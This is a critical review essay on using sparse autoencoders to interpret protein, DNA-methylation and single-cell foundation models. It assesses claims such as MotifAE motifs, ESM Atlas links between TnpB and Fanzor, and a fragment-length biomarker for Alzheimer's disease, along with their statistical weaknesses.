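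When a feature is active on an unlabelled protein, the label may be missing or the activation may be an error. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, presented at a 2025 ICML workshop, describes a pipeline that tries to distinguish these cases on a large scale. It compares features with more than 20 annotation sources and uses a language model to write descriptions. It also aligns the local three-dimensional structures around where a feature is active. If these structures are similar, the feature probably corresponds to a real structural element.

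The pipeline identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by their shape. It also tested features on metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA collected in places such as soil and seawater, often from microbes never grown in a laboratory. Of 10,240 features, 615 picked out consistently similar structures in unannotated metagenomic proteins. The pipeline used these features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to characterised ones.

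These are extensions too, and the structural check makes them more credible than a feature's activity alone. The check is better evidence of shape than of function, since proteins with similar folds can do different things. Structure-alignment programs can already assign folds without an SAE, so the main advantage here is speed, because looking up a feature takes the same time however large the database is. Only 6% of the pipeline's features passed the test on metagenomic proteins, so a researcher cannot assume that any given feature will be informative about an uncharacterised protein.

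The workshop paper also reports features that mark parts of proteins smaller than any existing database entry. Those would be new patterns for now, but nobody has yet found out whether the smaller parts have functions of their own.

### MotifAE and the search for new motifs

*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, by Hou, Liu and Shen, introduces MotifAE to find short motifs that no database contains. A standard SAE processes each residue separately, so a feature may switch on and off several times within one motif. MotifAE adds a smoothness loss that encourages nearby residues to have similar features.

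Let fᵢ be the list of feature strengths at residue i. MotifAE measures how much this list differs from those of the next three residues:

Dᵢ = (‖fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ‖₁, ‖fᵢ₊₂ − fᵢ‖₁, ‖fᵢ₊₃ − fᵢ‖₁)

The smoothness loss is the average of softmin(Dᵢ) · Dᵢ along the protein. The softmin function turns the three differences in Dᵢ into weights that sum to one, with most of the weight on the smallest. If the differences are 6, 1 and 5, the weights are about 0.007, 0.976 and 0.018. The weighted sum is about 1.1, close to the smallest difference and far below the mean of 4. A residue therefore has to resemble only one of its neighbours. This suits structures such as beta strands, where the pattern often alternates from one residue to the next.

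Hou and colleagues trained MotifAE, with 40,960 features, on the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, using about two million proteins. For comparison, they trained a standard SAE of the same size. They adjusted the loss weights so that both had about 46 active features per residue and similar reconstruction errors, which makes this a fair test of the smoothness loss.

For each of 270 motifs from the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, they looked for the feature that best separated residues inside the motif from residues outside it. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random residue inside the motif activates the feature more strongly than a random residue outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 177 experiments in which other laboratories had mutated a protein position by position, they also calculated the rank correlation between a feature's strength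 at each residue and the average damage that mutations there caused.

| Test | Measure | MotifAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known motifs | Median AUROC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Known motifs in disordered regions | Median AUROC | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Residue importance, all experiments | Median correlation | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Residue importance for stability | Median correlation | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Residue importance for activity | Median correlation | 0.52 | 0.40 |

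All these figures come from the best feature for each motif or experiment. Picking the best of 40,960 features makes both SAEs look better than they are, but it doesn't explain the difference between them. Smoothness clearly helps with recovery.

A feature can score highly for a motif without representing that motif in particular. One feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain (the C-terminus), and cannot distinguish between them. It does more than mark the position, since it was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there but only 39% of randomly chosen proteins.

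The candidates for new motifs come from 6,421 features that were active on stretches of 5 to 30 residues. For each feature, Hou and colleagues aligned up to 1,000 of these stretches and calculated how often each amino acid occurred at each of five positions. Some features gave clear patterns, such as LPLP (alternating leucine and proline) or two glutamines separated by a gap. The features far outnumber the 350 or so motifs in the database, but the number of distinct new motifs must be much smaller than 6,421, because about 400 features respond almost exclusively to one amino acid and several pairs of features gave the same pattern.

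These are at most new patterns. Hou and colleagues say only that features with well-defined patterns may correspond to novel motifs, and they leave connecting the patterns with functions to future studies. They compare MotifAE mainly with the standard SAE because, they say, no existing model can discover motifs systematically without labels. However, programs such as MEME have searched sets of protein sequences for recurring patterns since the 1990s. Running such a program on the same proteins would show how many of MotifAE's patterns it also finds.

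The stability results involve labels. In a variant called MotifAE-G, Hou and colleagues gave every feature an on/off switch and used measurements of how mutations affect the stability of small protein domains to learn which features to keep, ending up with 1,404. On test domains with less than 30% sequence identity to the training domains, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61. Unmodified ESM-2 reached 0.43 across the whole dataset, but it was not trained on stability measurements, so a supervised model trained on the same measurements would be a fairer comparison.

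The selected features were active mainly on residues buried inside the protein. When Hou and colleagues strengthened them during protein design, the model placed more water-avoiding amino acids at buried sites. Biochemists have long known that tight packing of such amino acids in the core makes proteins stable, so the features recovered an existing principle. It still counts as an unknown concept in Peng and colleagues' sense, because the researchers did not have to name it in advance. Hou and colleagues tested the designs only with FoldX, a program that estimates folding energy, and they say that laboratory tests are needed.

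Conservation scores, an older method that measures how little a position varies among related proteins, identified important residues at least as well as the best single MotifAE feature. Hou and colleagues reply that a conservation score cannot show why a position matters, whereas separate features could distinguish stability from, say, binding. Their experiment supports this for stability, but they note that most other experiments of this type cover a single protein each, which makes it hard to select features for other properties in the same way.

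### The ESM Atlas

Biohub's project is much larger. Its ESM Atlas, released on 27 May 2026, covers 6.8 billion proteins and includes predicted structures for 1.1 billion. The SAE behind the Atlas has 16,384 features and uses layer 60 of the 80 layers in ESMC 6B, the six-billion-parameter version of ESMC.

Biohub's *ESM Atlas* describes 7.7 million clusters of proteins with similar features. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the research, the clustering uses a Jaccard similarity of 0.6. Jaccard similarity is the number of features two proteins share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two proteins have 80 features each and share 60, they have 100 distinct features between them, so their similarity is 60/100, or 0.6. The procedure gave 230 million clusters, and the 7.7 million are those with more than 50 members.

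Biohub hopes this will reveal relationships that a sequence search would miss. Its *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* mentions proteins that have diverged greatly from a common ancestor and proteins that developed the same characteristics independently. Neurohive describes a feature for the nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn that positions the reactive atom in many enzymes. The feature was active on this turn in 75 of 99 enzymes, which had 25 different folds. Biochemists already knew about the elbow, so this is a rediscovery, but it would be difficult to make by comparing whole sequences.

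Some features are active in a huge number of proteins and reveal little about any one of them. Biohub therefore offers a weighting similar to one used in text search:

weight = (activation / maximum) × log(N / f)

The maximum is the feature's highest activation on any protein in UniRef90, a large collection of protein sequences. N is the number of proteins in the collection, and f is the number in which the feature is active. Suppose N is 200 million, and a feature is active in 20,000 proteins and reaches half its maximum in the protein under study. With natural logarithms, its weight is 0.5 × ln(10,000), or about 4.6. A feature that also reaches half its maximum but is active in half of all proteins gets 0.5 × ln(2), or about 0.35, so the rare feature counts about 13 times as much. This weighting makes distinctive features easier to spot, but it would also give a high weight to a feature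 that responds only to an unimportant oddity in a few sequences.

In its most prominent example of a new connection, Biohub says that the Atlas reveals evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life, and that existing databases have not captured these links. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) identifies the enzymes as TnpB, from bacteria and other prokaryotes, and Fanzor, from eukaryotes such as fungi. The Atlas places them together although their sequences have little in common. Both enzymes use a guide RNA to find the DNA they cut, as the CRISPR enzyme Cas12 does. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Salvatore Candido of Biohub says that CRISPR and Fanzor systems group together with "a bunch of new systems", and that the features they share offer a "mechanistic hypothesis" about why ESMC places them there.

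The published evidence for these links is computational. Besides the shared features, Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* describes structural similarities between CRISPR proteins and a gene editor identified in a soil fungus in 2023. If these similarities are between predicted structures, they are not a fully independent check on the links. ESMFold2, which predicted the Atlas's structures, takes ESMC's activations as its main input, so an error in how ESMC represents a protein could affect both the features and the structure. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist quoted in the article, wonders how well ESMFold2 predicts the structures of proteins that are very different from known ones. His team found earlier that the first ESMFold was not especially good at unusual structures, particularly those in metagenomic data.

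Biologists also knew about the main link already. Bao and Jurka described eukaryotic relatives of TnpB, now called Fanzor proteins, in 2013, and biologists regard TnpB as an ancestor of Cas12. Grouping the three is therefore a recovery, though a difficult one for a method that had no labels. The "new systems" would be extensions if they are also RNA-guided enzymes, which a laboratory could test by supplying each protein with guide RNA and checking whether it cuts the matching DNA.

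Candido's other example, TMEM65, comes closer to a confirmed finding. This membrane protein is linked to mitochondrial disease, and its function was unknown. In the Atlas it resembles proteins that transport ions across the membranes of cell compartments. Candido says studies have since confirmed the connection by identifying TMEM65 as a sodium–calcium exchanger.

However, some of the laboratory evidence predates the Atlas by more than a year. In April 2025, AZoLifeSciences' *New Protein Identified as Regulator of Mitochondrial Calcium Transport* (2025) reported that Temple University researchers had found that TMEM65 helps move calcium out of mitochondria. They described TMEM65 as a regulator of a known exchanger, NCLX, and not as an exchanger itself. The Atlas result agrees with the general conclusion that TMEM65 is involved in ion transport, so it is an extension with some independent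 support. It would count as a confirmed finding only if the features had suggested the function before the experiments established it.

In a different part of the project, Biohub's researchers searched for protein sequences that ESMFold2 predicted would bind to five proteins important in cancer and immunology. They report laboratory hit rates of 36–88% for small binders and 15–29% for antibody-derived designs. These results are good evidence that the models can predict binding, but not that SAEs lead to discoveries, because the design method used structure prediction and did not depend on anybody interpreting features.

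Candido also says that AI agents can make good guesses about an uncharacterised protein's function from the descriptions of its active features. The Biohub preprint does not cover this, but a separate project has used the features to predict what enzymes do.

### What an unmatched feature may be

A feature that matches nothing in a database is not necessarily a discovery. The database may be incomplete, the feature may mix several concepts, or it may be an artefact of the data or the SAE's training.

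Incomplete databases are the easiest of these problems to reduce. The annotation pipeline compares features with 20 sources instead of one, which will identify many that represent known biology missing from Swiss-Prot, like Simon and Zou's hexapeptide beta helix. These features are recoveries of known patterns rather than new findings, so a more thorough search will leave researchers with fewer candidates for discovery.

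Mixtures are harder to detect because they can look coherent. When Hou and colleagues aligned the stretches that activated each feature, their software searched for a single pattern and discarded stretches that did not fit. If a feature responds to two unrelated motifs, the published pattern may show only the more common one. Researchers can check for mixtures by seeing whether a feature splits in a larger dictionary, and Biohub has released SAEs with up to 131,072 features for the same layer.

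An artefact control like Simon and Zou's scrambled network does not help much with unmatched features, because it relies on annotations, which these features lack by definition. Structural consistency is a better test because it needs no label. It works less well for motifs in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, and many short motifs lie in such regions.

Even a real and coherent new feature may get a misleading description. Yoo's *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on the Biohub preprint of the same name, reports that GPT-5 agents wrote the Atlas's descriptions. The agents based each description on the Swiss-Prot proteins that activated the feature most strongly, then tested it on held-out data. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says that this process maps features onto known biology from databases. That is sensible for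 recovering known biology, but it could hide something new. If a feature responded to an undiscovered motif that occurs mainly in kinases, the description would probably be about kinases, and it might predict the feature's activity on other proteins quite well. Hou and colleagues make a similar criticism of Simon and Zou's descriptions and prefer to start from the sequence pattern.

Testing hypotheses should in principle expose false leads, so Peng and colleagues could reply that none of this matters much. But the amount of wasted work depends on how many leads are false. Suppose one unmatched feature in a hundred reflects an unknown function. A laboratory that tested 50 unmatched features at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none that do. If structural checks and comparisons with more databases raised the share to one in ten, 50 tests would find about five such features.

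## A test case: DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, and Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, reported that the lengths of DNA fragments in blood help to identify people with Alzheimer's disease. They found this by studying how a foundation model made the diagnosis. In *Life Sciences*, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The study, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, is more cautious and describes the steps in enough detail for readers to assess which ones needed an SAE.

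### Blood DNA and the Pleiades model

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where enzymes cut it into short pieces called cell-free DNA. The enzymes cut mostly between nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around. About 147 base pairs wrap around each spool and another 20 or so lie beside it, so the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs long (*Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, 2026). Fragments also carry chemical marks called methyl groups. Their pattern differs between cell types, so it can indicate which tissue a fragment came from.

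Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where each token is either one DNA letter or a methyl group. The version in this study has seven billion parameters. To use it for diagnosis, Prima Mente used more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The company kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. A second network merged the Pleiades vectors for all the fragments in each region, merged the regions into one vector per person, and classified the person as a patient or a control.

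The classifier worked well, but it was hard to tell which biological mechanisms lay behind its predictions, as Decoding Bio noted in *BioByte 127*, a 2025 newsletter that summarised the original Pleiades preprint.

### From nine features to eleven measurements

Goodfire first trained supervised probes on the last layer of Pleiades, the layer that the disease classifier uses. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but recovered less about where in the genome it came from. Methylation and length were therefore both available to the classifier, which might have been using either.

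To find out, the team trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. This method usually multiplies a feature's strength by the rate at which the output changes as the feature gets stronger. If a feature has strength 2 and the Alzheimer's score rises by 0.3 per unit of strength, its attribution is 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in methylation.

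Attribution is an approximation because it assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as a feature is reduced to zero. Deleting the features and measuring the loss of accuracy is a more direct test. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the team removed the main signals to look for weaker ones behind them, but it gives no numbers.

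The team also plotted the fragment vectors on their first three principal components. The fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length, and the curve's shape changed near 147 and 167 base pairs. Goodfire suggests that the model devotes extra capacity to these lengths. But it describes the shape inconsistently, calling 167 base pairs a point of minimum curvature in one passage and a peak in another.

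The last step replaced Pleiades with a classifier that a person can interpret. The team chose seven measurements of fragment length, such as the mean, the median and the fraction of fragments in certain size ranges, and computed them for 354 regions of the genome, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements for each person. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, ran a selection procedure on each, and kept the 11 measurements that it chose at least 90 times. The new classifier was a logistic regression on those 11 measurements.

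With 2,478 candidate measurements and only 81 people, good performance on those same people is weak evidence. Even if none of the measurements were related to Alzheimer's disease, about 124 would differ between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. Resampling removes only some of these, because a chance difference among the 81 people tends to reappear when the same people are drawn again. The selected measurements therefore need to be tested on people whose data were not used to choose them.

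### Results in a second cohort

Those people were 25 members of another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the first in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to methylation and to cell-type measurements, which estimate what share of the fragments in a region came from a given kind of cell.

| Measurements in the classifier | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% interval |
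|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, and 0.5 is again chance. Suppose 12 of the 25 people were patients and 13 were controls. That would make 156 patient–control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly. Each patient would be in 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08, which is more than the difference between length alone and all three measurements.

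The interval for length runs from an AUROC of 0.56, which would be useless in a clinic, to 0.95, which would be excellent. It narrowly excludes chance, which is 0.5. The result for methylation is compatible with no signal, but also with an AUROC as high as 0.79.

It is therefore uncertain whether length is even the better marker. The two estimates differ by 0.23, and if their errors were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. Both estimates come from the same 25 people, so their errors are probably related and the true interval could be narrower, but Goodfire reports no direct test of the difference.

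Other research also suggests that the weak results for methylation and cell type may be specific to this procedure. Horak's *Measuring DNA from dead nerve cells may help diagnose Alzheimer's* describes a study by the company Resonant that used methylation to estimate how much of the DNA in blood came from neurons. The share was above 5% in all 13 Alzheimer's patients and in only 10% of 25 older people without cognitive impairment. That study was just as small, and Resonant planned to sell a test based on it. Still, its results make it hard to conclude from an AUROC of 0.54 that cell-type measurements in general do not work.

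Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than chance (0.51, interval 0.41–0.62). The company takes this as a sign that the signal could help tell the two diseases apart. But a signal that came from how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would also fail on Parkinson's samples.

It is also unclear how much of Pleiades's ability the simple classifier captures. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for the full model, close to the simple classifier's 0.78. But the 0.82 comes from the original preprint, which used the 81-person cohort, so the two figures were probably measured on different people.

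### What the SAE contributed

The team was already considering fragment length before they trained the SAE, since they had built a probe to detect it. The SAE and attribution added evidence that, of the properties Pleiades encodes, the classifier relied mainly on length.

A supervised analysis could have produced much the same evidence. The length probe defines a direction in the model's activations, so one could delete that direction, measure how much diagnostic accuracy falls, and do the same for methylation. More simply, one could check whether people the classifier scored highly had unusual fragment lengths. The principal components also showed how prominent length was in the model, although they could not show that the classifier used it.

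These alternatives would miss a signal that nobody had thought to probe for, which is where Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be most useful. Here the search found a known quantity, but it also gave some assurance that no unsuspected signal accounted for most of the model's performance, which a pair of probes could not have done.

All three types of measurement in the table come straight from sequencing data. Any group with the same blood samples could have compared them without an SAE and mostly without Pleiades, whose only direct contribution was to suggest some of the size ranges.

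Another group would probably have thought of length, since cancer researchers had used fragment length for years. *At the dawn*, a review of the field, describes DELFI, a method that divides the genome into windows of five million base pairs and compares the number of short fragments (100–150 base pairs) with the number of long ones (151–220) in each. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, had measured lengths in 48 people with stroke and 20 healthy people.

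*Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review from September 2025, cites an earlier exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but significantly less of it at the peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire writes that the systematic use of fragment patterns in Alzheimer's disease "has not been explored". That may be fair, given the word "systematic", but the basic idea was not new.

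Other researchers have since linked DNA fragment patterns to Alzheimer's disease by conventional methods. Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, applied supervised analysis of fragment patterns to 1,576 people, some of whom had neurodegenerative conditions. An undated archive record for what seems to be an overlapping group of people, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, states that such patterns detected Alzheimer's disease in an analysis of 645 people. The record gives no accuracy figure, so its result cannot be compared with the 0.78, and these analyses cover more than fragment length. Still, the team tested a much larger group without interpreting a foundation model.

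Goodfire presents interpretability as a tool for "hypothesis triage", a way to decide which of many possible signals to test first, and does not claim that only an SAE could have found this one. This defence is reasonable, because laboratory time is expensive and the team would have started with methylation if it had not examined the model. But triage is more valuable when there are many plausible candidates and the right one would otherwise have been far down the list. For DNA fragments in blood, most specialists would have put length near the top.

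### Sample handling as an explanation

Attribution shows what a classifier uses, and a classifier trained on 81 people can use any difference between patients and controls, including how staff handled their blood samples. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect something other than disease.

Fragment length is especially sensitive to such differences. The *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* review says that collection tubes, preservatives, centrifugation and the enzymes used to prepare DNA for sequencing can significantly distort fragment patterns. In healthy people, the proportion of short fragments also rose half an hour after eating, and the trend had reversed by two hours. If the controls had fasted and the patients had not, a classifier could have learned to detect whether someone had recently eaten instead of whether they had Alzheimer's disease.

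Contamination is another possibility. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) studied 35 patients and 35 controls and found that about half the samples contained DNA of an unexpected fragment size. It made up 55% of the DNA in patients and 42% in controls, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.07). It was also associated with measured methylation, so the team corrected for it in every later analysis.

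Macías and colleagues also measured fragment size directly and found no significant difference between patients (median 167 base pairs) and controls (median 165). This is compatible with the Goodfire result because they looked at the typical size in the whole sample, whereas Goodfire ranked the 354 regions by average fragment length within each person and used only the ranks. If every fragment in a sample were a few base pairs shorter, the ranks would stay the same.

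The ranking was meant to reduce the effects of sample handling. It should remove effects that are equal across all regions, but it cannot remove those that are stronger in some regions than in others. For example, white blood cells that burst in the tube release their own DNA, which could alter the measurements unevenly. This is a real possibility because the selected measurements came from regions associated with immune cells as well as neural cells.

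The OPTIMA result is the best evidence against an artefact, because a difference in sample handling would have to affect similar regions in the same direction in both cohorts. That could happen if, in both, patients gave blood in a clinic and controls gave it at a research visit. Because the lower limit is 0.56, the bias would not have to be large to account for the result.

### Follow-up and grade

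In January 2026 Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and in its account written for prospective customers it promises a publication on the experimental validation. By early December 2026 neither company had released the larger-cohort results or the promised publication. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a paper on Pleiades, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, but its abstract does not mention Alzheimer's disease or fragment length.

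The nine features are recoveries, since fragment length is a familiar quantity. The link to Alzheimer's disease is an extension, because it applies an established cancer marker to a disease in which few people had tried it. Independent data support the link only weakly. Confirming it would require a larger test of the same 11 measurements, with no further selection and with patients' and controls' blood handled identically. In 400 people, an AUROC of 0.78 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.83. A useful test would also have to include the protein markers already in clinical use, since US regulators have cleared four blood tests for changes associated with the disease, according to National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026).

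## The view that features reflect correlation, not mechanism: single-cell models

The fragment-length signal for Alzheimer's disease may have come from sample handling. Sceptics worry more generally that a feature can be coherent and match a database entry well, yet reflect only that certain things occur together. Training rewards a network for using any regularity that helps it fill in hidden data, whether that regularity comes from a biological mechanism, shared ancestry or a laboratory's procedures. An SAE learns to reconstruct the network's activations, so it cannot separate mechanisms from other correlations if the network represents them the same way.

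The case for this view comes from a series of results rather than a single paper. The most important are by Ihor Kendiukhov, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who also advocates interpretability. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, he recommends SAEs as a general framework for studying biological models and attributes his main negative result to the model under study, not the SAE.

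### How a single-cell model represents a cell

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts each gene's RNA molecules in individual cells, which indicates how active the gene is. Geneformer, trained on about 30 million cells, divides each gene's activity by that gene's median across the training data, then ranks the cell's active genes by the result. A gene that is highly active in every cell therefore ranks high only in cells where it is unusually active. scGPT, trained on about 33 million cells, keeps the activity values and pairs each one with its gene's identity, for up to 1,200 genes per cell.

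At every layer, each gene's activation is a list of 1,152 numbers in the version of Geneformer that Kendiukhov studied and 512 in scGPT. The activation depends on the other genes in the cell as well as the gene itself, so the same gene has different activations in a T cell and a kidney cell.

The training data are snapshots that show which genes are active together (co-expression), but not what happens when one of them is changed. One gene regulates another when it affects that gene's activity, often by producing a transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and turns other genes up or down. Regulation causes co-expression, but two genes may also be co-expressed because they share a regulator, are active in the same cell type, or both respond to the stress of preparing a tissue sample.

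A simple case shows why snapshots may not be enough. Suppose genes A and B are both on in 45% of cells and both off in another 45%, while 5% of cells have only A on and 5% have only B on. A model that knows the state of A can predict B with 90% accuracy. These percentages could arise in at least three ways, which differ in what happens when a researcher silences A:

| Link between the genes | Cells with B on before silencing A | Cells with B on after silencing A |
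|---|---|---|
| A switches on B | 50% | 10% |
| B switches on A | 50% | 50% |
| A third gene switches on both | 50% | 50% |

Training a model to predict hidden genes does not favor one of these explanations over another. With many genes and some further assumptions, statistical methods can sometimes infer direction from snapshots, so the example does not rule out that Geneformer learned regulation. Experiments are needed to determine whether it did.

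### An atlas of 107,000 features

Kendiukhov's atlas, released in March 2026, covers every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. He trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features per gene and a dictionary four times as wide as the layer. He used 2,000 untreated cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line, as inputs for Geneformer, and 3,000 human immune, kidney and lung cells for scGPT.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
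|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dictionary entries per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features across all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with at least one significant database match | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |

Many of the features seem to make biological sense. One in Geneformer's first layer is most active on MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, which all take part in cell division. Some features also influence the model's predictions selectively. When Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated Geneformer features to zero, one at a time, the effect on genes in the feature's annotation was a median of 2.36 times the effect on other genes. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which means no selectivity. That test was probably too harsh, because he had not kept the original activity values and had to give every gene the same value.

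Two of Kendiukhov's figures for Geneformer are less impressive than they sound. He describes the model as storing at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but that count covers all the layers, and each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions and its own dictionary. Within a layer the ratio is about four, which he fixed by choosing the dictionary size. He also reports that 99.8% of the features match none of the 50 main directions found by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. Even if each direction had matched one feature, about 99% of the features would still have had no match.

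### What an enrichment test measures

The database matches come from enrichment tests. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with gene lists from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulatory relationships. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 20 genes drawn at random would overlap with a list at least as much as these 20 do. A correction for multiple testing limits the expected share of false matches to 5%.

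For example, suppose a pathway contains 100 of 10,000 genes. Twenty random genes would include 0.2 pathway genes on average. If a feature's top 20 genes include four from the pathway, the probability of this by chance is about 4 in 100,000. The feature would probably count as annotated even though the other 16 genes are not in the pathway.

This calculation treats the genes as independent draws, but cells tend to express genes with related functions together. Almost any group of strongly co-expressed genes will therefore overlap with some pathway more than a random group does. A researcher could find such groups from correlations in the raw data, without a foundation model or an SAE. STRING, one of the five databases, even uses co-expression as evidence that two proteins are associated. A significant match shows that the top genes are not a random collection, but co-expression alone would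 be enough to produce that result.

The lists also overlap heavily, and an annotated Geneformer feature has nearly eight matches on average. Fewer than 1% of matches are to TRRUST, the database of transcription factors and their targets, but TRRUST is also much smaller than the main pathway databases. Groups of co-expressed genes from the same cells would be a more informative baseline, alongside the random dictionaries that some protein studies use.

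Enrichment tests can also miss real biology. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* that the Gene Ontology assigns no biological process to 270 of the 1,200 genes in their scGPT inputs, or to 5,113 of the 8,000 for scVI, an older and smaller model. A feature for a poorly studied process may therefore match no annotated process. Kendiukhov's atlas offers some evidence that unmatched features are not noise, since at least 95% of them belong to groups of features that are often active together and include matched ones. He acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups and they cover nearly every feature.

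### The gene-silencing test

Biological models are a good test bed for interpretability because researchers can compare features with experiments on real cells. Kendiukhov's atlas uses data from another team's large experiment. That team silenced genes in K562 cells with CRISPRi, which blocks a chosen gene without cutting the DNA, and then measured the RNA in each cell.

Kendiukhov chose 100 silenced genes, 48 of which produce transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. For each gene, he ran 20 cells in which it was silenced through Geneformer and encoded the layer 11 activations with the SAE. He counted a feature as responding if the difference between its activation in these cells and in untreated cells was statistically significant and large enough. For each transcription factor, he then used an enrichment test to check whether the top genes of the responding features included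 more of its known targets than expected by chance.

Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, and about 2.5 features on average. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) produced a response that matched their targets. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success. Even with this small sample, the 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17% is entirely below that threshold.

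One possible reason was that the SAE had been trained on a single cell line, in which many transcription factors do little. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on an equal mix of activations from K562 and from immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of matching factors at layer 11 rose from three to five, but none of the original three (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) was among the five. If the test passed 5% of factors by chance, it would pass two or three of the 48 each time, and different ones each time, so most of the matches may be false.

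### Is the model or the test at fault?

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck. More varied training data for the SAE brought only small, unsystematic gains, and the share of features with a transcription factor among their top genes fell from 64.5% to 60.5%. He reasons that the improvement would have been consistent if the first SAE had failed only because its training data were too narrow. He suggests that training models on snapshots favours co-expression, and that they would need to learn from perturbation experiments to represent regulation.

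The comparison is too limited to support this conclusion. The new SAEs had the same dictionary size and number of active features (32) as the old ones, so a different design might still recover regulatory information that both missed. TRRUST records only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and 20 cells per gene give noisy estimates. A useful control would apply the same test to the raw changes in gene activity in those cells. If these did not match the TRRUST lists either, the problem would lie in the data or the database, and the result would provide little evidence about Geneformer.

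A more basic limitation is that Geneformer received cells in which the silencing had already taken effect, so it did not have to predict the consequences. The test instead measures whether the targets of one transcription factor are grouped in the same features. A model could pass without encoding regulation if the targets happened to be strongly co-expressed, or fail despite encoding it well if it spread the targets across features for the different processes they serve.

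Two other analyses by Kendiukhov make the argument less dependent on this one test. The earlier one concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each gene's activation draws on those of other genes. Kendiukhov's atlas summarises 37 analyses, in Geneformer and scGPT, of whether a high weight between a transcription factor and another gene is a sign of regulation. Simple properties of individual genes, such as how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell, were better predictors than attention, and adding attention scores for pairs of genes did not improve the predictions. A highly variable gene is likely to change after almost any disturbance, so one can often predict that it will respond without knowing what regulates it. Disabling the parts of the attention mechanism that seemed most closely related to regulation also had no effect on the model's behaviour.

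### From one feature to the next

The later analysis, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), examines how features affect one another. Kendiukhov distinguishes causes inside the model, where changing one feature changes another, from causes in the cell, where changing one gene changes another. He set features to zero one at a time, recorded which features in later layers changed, and found 96,892 links across the two models. In one example, a DNA damage response feature affects later features for DNA replication and two cell-cycle transitions, which resembles the way a damaged cell stops dividing.

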